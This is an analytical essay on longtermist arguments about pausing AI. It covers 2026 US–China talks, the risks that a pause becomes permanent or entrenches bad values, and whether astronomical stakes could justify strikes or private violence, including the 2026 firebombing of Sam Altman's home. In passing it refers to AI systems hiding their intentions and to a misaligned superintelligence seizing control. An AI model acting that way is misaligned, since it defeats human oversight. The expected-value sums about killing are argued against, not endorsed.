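In September 2026, the US and China announced a hotline for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Bessent later said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

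At a meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. He also said that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. The US had issued new chip restrictions three days before the meeting, and the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported that two Chinese ministries objected (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

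The announced measures resemble the early steps in the MIRI plan, which begins with transparency and building confidence and works up to a halt. Sharing test methods could also make a rival's system safer if the rival got ahead. But none of the measures limits how large a model either country may train or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. The two governments would have to go much further before a company in either country could stop for a year and know that its foreign rivals had stopped too.

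### Whether these are only objections to a failed pause

Supporters of a pause answer that much of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail. If companies continue development abroad, or if chips and algorithms keep improving, the pause that supporters want hasn't happened.

This is a fair defence of the goal, but campaigners can't choose whether their pause succeeds. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of producing a verified agreement that cuts the risk from 10% to 6%, and a 30% chance of producing a partial pause that raises it to 12%. Otherwise nothing changes. The expected change in risk is:

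0.2 × (−4) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.2 percentage points

The campaign is just worth it. If the chance of a partial pause rose above 40%, it would do more harm than good.

Some of Bostrom's fears about campaigning for a pause look less serious after 2026. He worried that if people ignored the calls and no catastrophe followed, nobody would listen to later warnings. Companies largely ignored calls for a pause in 2023, yet three years later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were proposing limits. That also counts against his fear that leading companies would unite to play down the risk. His warning that campaigning could intensify international competition is harder to assess, because the United States and China were already competing over AI before anyone in power took a pause seriously.

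A pause agreement that also covered chips and algorithms would leave a smaller overhang, but it would be harder to negotiate and verify, and it would stop more research that might help with safety. Belrose opposes even a successful global pause because she fears that the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

A government could make a harmful partial pause less likely by passing limits that take effect only when its main rivals accept the same ones. If negotiations with them failed, the risk in the example would stay at 10% instead of rising to 12%. But companies would keep building more dangerous systems during the negotiations. Lifland would rather pause first and resume if the negotiations failed, which would use up some of the American lead to allow time to negotiate.

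## How a delay could lock in stagnation or worse values

If every country capable of building advanced AI joined a pause, no rival could take the lead, but no outsider could restart development if the members never lifted the pause. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so longtermists can't assume that an endless pause is safe. They also have to ask whether the people and values in charge after a long pause would be worse than today's.

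### How a temporary pause could become indefinite

In 2023, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws would delay advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He pointed out that some moratoriums on technology end quickly, as scientists' voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research did in the 1970s, but others become lasting bans. A 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty in 1963, and nobody knows whether governments will ever lift their bans on human cloning.

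Governments might write an indefinite pause into law from the start if people came to fear AI as they fear cloning. They might instead keep extending a short pause. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear power plants. Or governments might allow AI in principle but set rules that no company could meet. Building a nuclear power plant is legal in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

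Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default. If a law required companies to prove a system was safe, they would have to show it was not hiding its intentions, and he doubted they could do this even given decades. Restarting would also look more dangerous each year as unused computing power built up.

In 2026, Bostrom described another mechanism, in which governments could put off superintelligence each time the launch date arrived, much as someone who has resolved to swim may stand beside the cold water and keep deciding to wait another minute. This could happen even if everyone involved was consistent, provided that the people with influence over the date were always healthy, middle-aged and likely to gain personally from waiting a few decades. By the time they were old and wanted to hurry, younger people with the same reasons for waiting would have replaced them. Bostrom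 thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he is more worried about a world in which one dominant country or an international body controls the timing.

Nick Bostrom has long thought that humanity should build superintelligence eventually. In the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2016), he said it would be "a tragedy" if nobody ever did. By 2023, he thought it possible but unlikely that humanity would never build it, according to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*.

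### Whether a lasting ban needs a world police state

Barnett thought that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government with intrusive surveillance powers. A country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments already fail to get rid of tax havens, even though a country gains much less from being a tax haven than it might from breaking the ban.

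Enforcement would also become harder as AI became cheaper to train. Training a human-level AI might eventually take only 10^24 operations, based on one estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. If an international ban on better chips made computing eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware could cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and governments would have to police research and the exchange of ideas to stop their development. Barnett feared that such a regime would create distrust that outlasted it, much as East German political attitudes have outlasted communist rule.

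MIRI replies that a halt could work without every country taking part, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter violations. This is more convincing for a ten-year pause than for a hundred-year one. If algorithms kept improving, people would eventually be able to violate the halt with too few chips to be noticed. But algorithms might improve much more slowly during a long pause, since money and talented researchers would move to other industries.

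The history of nuclear technology also counts against the idea that only a world dictatorship could enforce a ban. In 1961, Bertrand Russell argued that peace required a world authority with irresistible military power. Nobody created one, yet only about ten countries have nuclear weapons. Nuclear power also fell far short of expectations without any such authority. In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected it to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has stayed at about a fifth since the late 1980s, while other industries continued to grow.

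This is good evidence that ordinary institutions can hold back a technology for about fifty years. It also supports Barnett's other claim, that restrictions can last much longer than people expect. But nuclear weapons and power plants never became cheap enough for small groups to build in secret. Treaties also don't always stop governments. The Soviet Union, for example, kept developing biological weapons after promising not to.

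Barnett's two fears partly offset each other. If a very long pause required a world police state, most countries would probably end the pause rather than submit to one. AI would also offer each new generation enormous benefits, so supporters of the ban would have to keep winning the argument for it. A ban lasting thousands of years therefore seems unlikely, though one lasting several decades is much easier to imagine. Barnett himself did not find a permanent ban particularly plausible.

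### What stagnation would cost

Some longtermists argue that never developing advanced AI would be nearly as bad as extinction. People might need such AI to control dangerous biotechnology, or to run settlements so far apart that messages between them take years. If humanity survived without AI but achieved only a billionth of its potential, it would lose almost as much as if it had died out.

The argument assumes that humanity can't achieve most of that potential without advanced AI. This is plausible on the total view, because much of the future's possible value then lies in digital minds and distant galaxies, though people could still make progress in medicine, energy and spaceflight. Someone who mainly wants a long and happy future on Earth would lose much less without advanced AI.

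Even for a supporter of the total view, a long ban is very different from a permanent one. A thousand-year ban would use up only a millionth of a billion-year future. As with shorter delays, the greater danger is another catastrophe in the meantime. If e is the yearly chance that the ban ends and h is again the yearly background risk, the chance that the ban ends in time is:

e / (e + h)

Suppose h is 0.1% and the ban lasts a hundred years on average, so that e is 1%. The chance that the ban ends in time is then about 91%. If AI would carry a 10% risk without the ban, a ban that removed this risk entirely would raise the total chance of a good outcome only from 90% to about 91%. A ban that cut the risk only to 8% would lower the total chance to about 84%. With that smaller reduction in risk, the ban would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about 22 years on average.

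A pause that usually ended quickly could still fail this test if it sometimes became permanent. With the same cut in AI risk, from 10% to 8%, a 2.2% chance that the pause never ended would cancel the benefit, since 0.92 × 0.978 is about 0.90.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill give longtermists a reason to wait that does not depend on making AI safer. They propose a *long reflection*, a safe period in which humanity works out what is valuable before making irreversible decisions about the future. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord as writing that once existential risk is very low, we will be "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us". EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects suggestions for how long this might take, from a few centuries to a million years.

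*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces interviews in which MacAskill explains the long reflection. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, so MacAskill thinks people today are probably making equally serious moral mistakes. He imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what matters. For a civilisation that could last billions of years, he says, this would be like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. AI systems could suggest arguments, but he thinks it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it. In his view, people should make the final judgements themselves or hand them over only gradually.

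Comparing the time lost to delay with the value it could add supports his view. Reflecting for 10,000 years would be worthwhile if it made a billion-year future more than 0.001% better, provided that civilisation stayed safe in the meantime.

A pause in AI today would not meet that condition. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation would have about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. MacAskill's proposal assumes that extinction risk has already fallen almost to zero and that people have far better technology than today. They might need aligned AI to reach that point, and it could also help them finish reflecting much sooner.

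The long reflection is therefore mainly a reason to postpone permanent decisions, such as who may settle the galaxies. It is a reason to postpone AI only if building AI would force those decisions on us, which could easily happen. A misaligned superintelligence could take control before the reflection was finished, and a government with an obedient one could impose its own values forever. If people could build AI without either outcome, they could reflect afterwards.

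According to an EA Forum summary, Robin Hanson and Felix Stocker argue that removing nearly all existential risk would probably require irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and human enhancement. These are among the decisions that people are supposed to leave until the long reflection. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that humanity could ever reach that period.

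MacAskill now uses a broader term, *viatopia*, for a state of society from which people can steer towards a very good future. According to Forethought, the long reflection is only one form this could take. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which made a process for decisions permanent without fixing their results. Society would not need to settle every important choice before reaching a viatopia, but somebody would still have to choose the process.

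### How values and power could worsen during the wait

In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks (2022) argues that a society that stopped growing might become worse at thinking about ethics. People who misunderstood the world have lost out in war and trade, and without that pressure, ideas might spread because people enjoyed believing them or because disagreeing with them carried a stigma. Without economic growth, one group can gain only at another's expense, so people put more effort into political struggles and use moral arguments to demand a larger share. Bostrom similarly worries that an AI pause could cause a recession and make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

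This objection is stronger against centuries of stagnation than against a five-year limit on training the largest AI models, which would leave most of the economy free to grow. It is also unclear whether wealth and competition make people better at ethics. Larks's main example, that universities have become less truth-seeking than private companies, is open to dispute.

Barnett also argues that if human values are so fragile that a small mistake in an AI's goals could ruin the future, longtermists should worry that human values will change for the worse while they wait. They can reply that change alone is no reason to hurry. If values are as likely to improve by 3% as to worsen by 3%, the expected value of the future stays the same. Drift counts against delay only if we have reason to expect values to get worse. Political trends in many countries look poor over the past decade but very good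 over the past century, so the evidence depends on the period we choose.

A clearer worry is who would control the pause. Suppose a government bans companies from training advanced AI but exempts its own security services. It could use the best existing models to watch its opponents. It could also decide for itself when it was safe to restart, and by then it might have no serious rivals left. Bostrom thinks exemptions for national security make coups and concentration of power more likely.

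A verified international ban with no exemptions would reduce this danger, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere. Its enforcement system might also lead towards global totalitarianism.

### When a safer pause makes the future worse

The split between existential and trajectory impact gives a way to weigh these dangers against the gain in safety. Suppose a pause cuts existential risk from 10% to 8%, but worse institutions lower the value of surviving futures by 3%. If a surviving future without the pause is worth 1, the pause changes expected value by:

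0.02 − 0.92 × 0.03 = −0.0076

The pause does more harm than good, even though it prevents a fifth of all existential risk. If it lowered the value of surviving futures by only 2%, the result would be positive:

0.02 − 0.92 × 0.02 = 0.0016

The table shows the largest loss of value that would leave a pause worthwhile.

| Existential risk without the pause | Risk with the pause | Largest acceptable loss of value |
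|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 8% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 48% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 40% | 16.7% |

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can therefore accept more damage to institutions, but the losses add up. If a pause cut the risk from 10% to 8%, either a 1% chance that the pause never ends or a 1.5% loss of value would be acceptable. Both together would bring expected value down to 0.897, just below the 0.9 expected without a pause.

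These figures assume that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. If a takeover by misaligned AI left half as much value as human control, the cut in risk would be worth only 0.01, and even a 2% loss of value would make the pause a mistake.

By the same calculation, a pause can be worthwhile even if it makes catastrophe more likely. If waiting raised the risk from 10% to 12% but gave people time to improve surviving futures by 3%, it would add 0.0064 to expected value. This is the simplest version of the case for reflection. Nobody can measure a 3% change in the value of the far future, so when a pause would cut risk only slightly, people who agree about AI safety could still disagree about pausing because they expect politics to go differently.

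### Expiry dates and conditions for restarting

Some pauses are much less likely to become permanent than others. If the leading company pauses to run extra safety tests, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, and no government has to agree to lift it. Bostrom thinks the United States and China could also agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. He thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

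The reason for a ban also matters, because it affects what would count as grounds for lifting it. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, welcomed a US ban on an Anthropic model in June 2026 as a precedent for pausing AI, although he thought the government's rationale was foolish. Someone worried that a pause could become permanent might draw the opposite lesson, since a government that can stop a model for a bad reason can also keep it banned for a bad reason.

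An expiry date, like the reauthorisation clauses that MacAskill and Assadi suggest for treaties, ends a pause unless governments act to extend it. Suppose a pause lapses unless its members renew it every five years. If each renewal has a 50% chance of passing, the pause lasts ten years on average. At 80%, it lasts an average of 25 years, slightly longer than the 22-year limit in the earlier example. The votes would not really be independent, because a body that had renewed the pause four times might do so again out of habit. Political deadlock could also block renewal and end the pause while AI was still dangerous.

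Governments could tie the end of the pause to progress on safety, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that it remains unclear which conditions for restarting they should use. Anthropic has acknowledged that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but according to a commentary from the National University of Singapore, the company's report specifies none of these. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls for preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which leaves room for lifting the ban when conditions change but does not specify what would have to change.

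If companies had to prove their systems completely safe before restarting development, they might never restart, for the reason Barnett gave. A better condition would set an acceptable level of risk and name the tests that would count as evidence. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a consensus among researchers, but this could still give a few determined sceptics a veto unless the treaty specified how much agreement was enough.

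Governments could combine the two methods by requiring a larger majority for each renewal. A simple majority might be enough for the first extension, while a fourth might need three-quarters of the members. The pause would be easy to extend early on, when researchers knew least about the danger, but its supporters would need stronger evidence to extend it later, and a small group that benefited from it could not prolong it alone.

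## Whether astronomical stakes justify drastic measures

Expiry dates and renewal votes limit how long governments can restrict AI, but not what people may do to stop its development. If a tiny cut in existential risk is worth more than billions of lives, it might also seem to justify coercion, mass surveillance, war or murder.

### How the argument runs

The argument that worries critics of longtermism has three premises and a conclusion:

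1. People ought to do whatever has the highest expected value.
2. Because the future could be so large, a minute cut in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving an enormous number of lives today.
3. Some coercive or violent act against AI development would bring about such a cut.
4. So people ought to carry out that act, even if it does terrible harm now.

On Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives if humanity never leaves Earth, an act that killed a million people would break even if it cut existential risk by one part in ten billion:

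10^16 × 10^-10 = 10^6

The acts in question differ greatly. Under lawful regulation, a legislature restricts AI and courts enforce the restriction, as they do with medicines and aircraft. States enforce a treaty by pressuring another state through sanctions or, as a last resort, military force. Private violence is when individuals attack people or property on their own authority.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to support longtermism, raised the worry in a series of articles in 2021. In *The Hinge of History*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2021) agreed that focusing on existential risk can shrink present problems to almost nothing "while justifying almost anything" that helps humanity survive long enough to spread beyond Earth. In the full essay, which Common Dreams (2021) reprinted, he points out that Marx's vision of communism gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for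 their crimes. He doesn't suggest that any present longtermist would accept atrocities, but adds that Marx never expected a regime governing in his name to terrorise its people. Adam Becker, a science journalist, argues in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever* that dreams of a limitless future in space give powerful people in the technology industry an excuse to ignore moral limits.

These comparisons show how people can misuse the promise of an enormous future good, but not that longtermism implies the crimes, because a longtermist can reject premise 1 or premise 3.

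Singer advises reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now. He thinks that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely to improve the long-term future as almost anything else, and will do good in any case. Prindle Institute (2022) uses this advice to answer the charge that longtermism leads to fanaticism, in the ordinary sense of the word. If the best way to help future people is to build fairer societies today, longtermists have little reason to sacrifice anyone. But whether it is the best way is an empirical question, and the claim is doubtful for a danger as specific as AI. Someone who expects a misaligned superintelligence within five years will probably think that inspections would reduce the risk more than schools would.

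### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Torres and other critics often cite Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which describes worldwide surveillance. The paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even in his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, and governments respond with informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions.

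His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- No institution can reliably solve the most dangerous problems between states.
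- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it's false.

He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and human officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. He also predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

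Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than these passages may suggest out of context. He says the hypothesis gives us a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen policing and global governance, one that other considerations might outweigh, and he leaves open whether doing so would be desirable overall. He warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He suggests that people might start with limited measures, such as background checks for staff in some biological laboratories.

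His argument also doesn't depend on astronomical stakes. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. Someone who cared only about people alive today could therefore accept his argument. Longtermism makes both extinction and permanent tyranny seem worse. The danger of tyranny can outweigh the danger of extinction, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of a world government that removed a 1% risk of extinction but made the future 5% less valuable.

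A black ball might give only days or hours of warning, so Bostrom thinks governments might have to build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky, but thinks the risk might be worth accepting. That risk would accumulate. A 0.5% chance each year that somebody used the system to seize power permanently would add up to about 22% over fifty years. Surveillance might also radicalise people who would otherwise have been harmless.

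Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

For AI, governments would need surveillance like this only if training became too cheap for inspectors to detect, which Barnett worried would happen under a lasting ban.

### Enforcing a ban by state force

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that a powerful state or coalition might, as a last resort, have to act against an existential risk without waiting for international agreement, even if this infringed other countries' sovereignty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, applied a similar idea to AI in a TIME article in March 2023. He thought that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training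 runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that to enforce the ban, states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

Some readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had called for law and a treaty. He said that every law ultimately depends on force, and that he had been open about the force his proposal might require so that others could argue it was too much. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, again argue for an international ban that states would enforce by military means as a last resort. Neither the article nor the book advocates attacks by individuals.

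An example shows when the size of the future affects the case for a military strike. Suppose a country outside a treaty is building a data centre that would raise the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. An airstrike would remove this risk but carry a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, which would kill two billion people on average and have a 2% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe.

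| | Expected deaths among people alive now | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| No strike | 80 million | 1 percentage point |
| Strike | 100 million | 0.1 percentage points |

Someone who counted only the deaths of people alive now would oppose the strike, while someone who followed maxipok would support it. So the longtermist argument can, in principle, support a war that ordinary concern for human life would rule out. If the data centre added ten percentage points of risk, both people would support the strike. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is much greater, so he can reach his conclusion without giving any weight to future people. Critics who reject longtermism therefore still have to dispute his probabilities.

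The example assumes that the strike works. If it had only a one in ten chance of ending the project, it would remove 0.1 percentage points of AI risk on average, as much as it would add through nuclear war. The strike might also lead the country to build a hidden data centre and race harder.

Ordinary regulation is also coercive, but the case for it doesn't require this kind of calculation. If a government requires a licence to train the largest models, the rule burdens a few companies, which can challenge it in court, and a later legislature can repeal it.

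### Why the best outcome need not be permissible

Many moral theories include *side constraints*, which are limits on what we may do to people even to get a better result. For example, most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Anyone who accepts side constraints can agree that an act would have the best expected outcome and still think it wrong.

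Greaves and MacAskill distinguish the claim that far-future effects matter most to the value of our options from the claim that they matter most to what we ought to do. To get from the first claim to the second, they argue that we ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, no serious side constraint applies, and the choice requires comparatively little personal sacrifice. They think the most important decisions people face today meet these conditions. Their argument can therefore support a philanthropist's decision to fund AI safety instead of an art gallery, but it doesn't extend to bombing a laboratory, because that would violate people's rights.

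That leaves open whether high enough stakes could override rights. Absolutists hold that no stakes could, but they may have to let everyone die when harming one innocent person would save them. Other philosophers accept *threshold deontology*, on which rights hold until the consequences of respecting them become bad enough. Longtermism might seem to imply that the stakes of every decision exceed the threshold.

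Whether astronomical stakes justify drastic measures depends on which lives count towards the threshold for permitting such measures. Suppose that we may kill one innocent person only if this saves at least a million lives in expectation, and that killing someone would cut existential risk by 10^-8. If 10^16 future lives count, the killing saves 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times more than necessary. If only the eight billion people alive now count, it saves 80 lives in expectation and is wrong.

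There are reasons to count in the second way. Someone might think that only another person's claim can override a right, and that people who never exist have no claims. On the partially aggregative views that Heikkinen discussed, a one in 100 million chance of benefiting gives each future person only an extremely weak claim. A threshold might also require that the harm be necessary and very likely to achieve its purpose, much as the usual conditions on self-defence do.

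Even with these restrictions, rights might give way if enough were at stake. An act certain to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would save, in expectation, 800 million people now alive. Nobody planning an attack on an AI company could know that it would have such an effect, but that doesn't show that rights are strong enough to forbid the attack if someone did know.

Side constraints also apply differently to states and individuals. Most moral theories allow force against people who threaten others' lives when milder measures have failed. That could justify a state's strike on a data centre after inspectors had confirmed a violation and the government responsible had ignored repeated warnings, though the strike might still kill cleaners and guards who threatened nobody. It could not justify someone attacking an executive because of their own forecast about AI when they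 could still campaign, vote, go to court or publish their evidence.

A strict utilitarian rejects side constraints altogether, so to avoid the drastic conclusion, they have to show that violence would have bad consequences.

### Why large stakes don't make violence work

As with delay, the size of the future doesn't tell us whether an act would raise or lower existential risk. Suppose there will be 10^16 future lives, and that an act has a 40% chance of cutting existential risk by 10^-6 and a 60% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected effect is:

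(0.4 − 0.6) × 10^-6 × 10^16 = −2 × 10^9

The act costs two billion lives in expectation. If the future contained 10^24 lives, it would cost 2 × 10^17.

Private violence against AI developers would probably raise the risk it was meant to reduce. After an attack, companies would probably become more secretive, and governments might start to treat safety campaigners as a security threat. Officials considering regulation could worry about seeming to give in to terrorists. Researchers at different companies would find it harder to trust each other, and a verified international agreement needs trust. Stopping one company could also put a less careful one in the lead. Ord warned in *The Precipice* that one person acting without integrity for a vitally important cause could damage the whole cause.

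The person who acts is also likely to be someone who has misjudged the effects. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose an attack would do harm, a hundred people could carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of mistakenly concluding that it would help. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

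1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a hundred people could each carry out an attack, one person's misjudgement could cause it even if the other ninety-nine judged correctly. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse, and recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think instead of acting on their own judgement. The same problem affects the launch of superintelligence, because if ten companies can each launch it alone, the most optimistic one determines when it happens. The curse is therefore also a reason for companies and governments to decide together.

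But for a utilitarian, these replies hold only in practice. If the chances in the first example were reversed, the act would save two billion lives in expectation, and utilitarianism would not forbid it. Deaths the attack caused directly would hardly affect the total. Someone 51% confident of success would still expect to save 200 million lives.

Utilitarians can still have good reason to adopt a firm rule against private violence. Suppose that only one in a hundred violent schemes would reduce existential risk, that the rest would do harm, and that people judge any given scheme correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 schemes, they would approve nine of the ten that would help and 99 of the 990 that would do harm, so about 92% of the schemes they approved would be harmful. They would need to judge more than 99% of schemes correctly before their approval was more likely to be right than wrong.

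Even someone who has carefully calculated that violence would help should conclude that they have probably made a mistake. This reasoning applies most strongly to people who reason alone or in a small group that already agrees with them, and it doesn't depend on any claim about rights.

The reply is weaker against enforcement by states, because a treaty can require independent inspectors to examine the evidence, give the accused country a chance to answer, and make several governments agree before anyone uses force. These procedures reduce the chance that the most alarmed person decides for everyone else, but they can't eliminate it. Governments also misjudge threats and have gone to war over faulty intelligence. Since a mistake could start a nuclear war, longtermists should demand much stronger evidence for a strike than for a licensing law.

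### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of an apparent threat from a former associate of the activist group Stop AI. The group said it was committed to non-violence.

A more serious case followed on 10 April 2026. Authorities allege that a 20-year-old Texas man threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters (Associated Press, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). Nobody was hurt. Police found a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction" and advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

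The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home has pleaded not guilty to federal charges and to state charges that include attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), she called the case "a property crime at best".

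The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes an essay the accused published earlier that year. He wrote that a few men at the top had decided to build something that could wipe out humanity, and he praised the warrior willing to kill for his ideas. The case suggests that a belief in imminent extinction can be dangerous in someone who may be seriously ill. It is poor evidence that longtermist calculations lead to violence, because people can fear extinction without giving any weight to the far future.

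Not all violence against the industry comes from fear of extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a new data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Residents had objected to the centre's water and power use and to pollution. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) describes a study of both cases by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The researchers classed both attacks as terrorism and thought that opposition to AI could become a new motive for it in the United States. But they found no links between the attackers and no coordinated campaign, and opposition to AI remains mostly peaceful. Their main concern is that some opponents may come to see violence as legitimate and necessary.

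Safety organisations condemned the attack on Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, said the man had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages but had no other involvement. A moderator had warned him about one of them. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to calm their rhetoric and tactics.

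There is no sign that the attack made AI safer. OpenAI's pauses later in the year followed evidence about its own models' capabilities and behavior. Meanwhile, campaigners had to spend time explaining that they had no connection to an alleged attempted murder.

Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported experts' view that not only warnings about AI but also enthusiasm for it contributes to extremism, because people can become desperate when they hear that disruptive AI is inevitable. PauseAI similarly warned after the attack that if people with legitimate concerns have no peaceful way to act on them, more of them may act alone. If so, lawful campaigns for regulation help prevent violence, and governments that treated such campaigns as extremism would make violence more likely.
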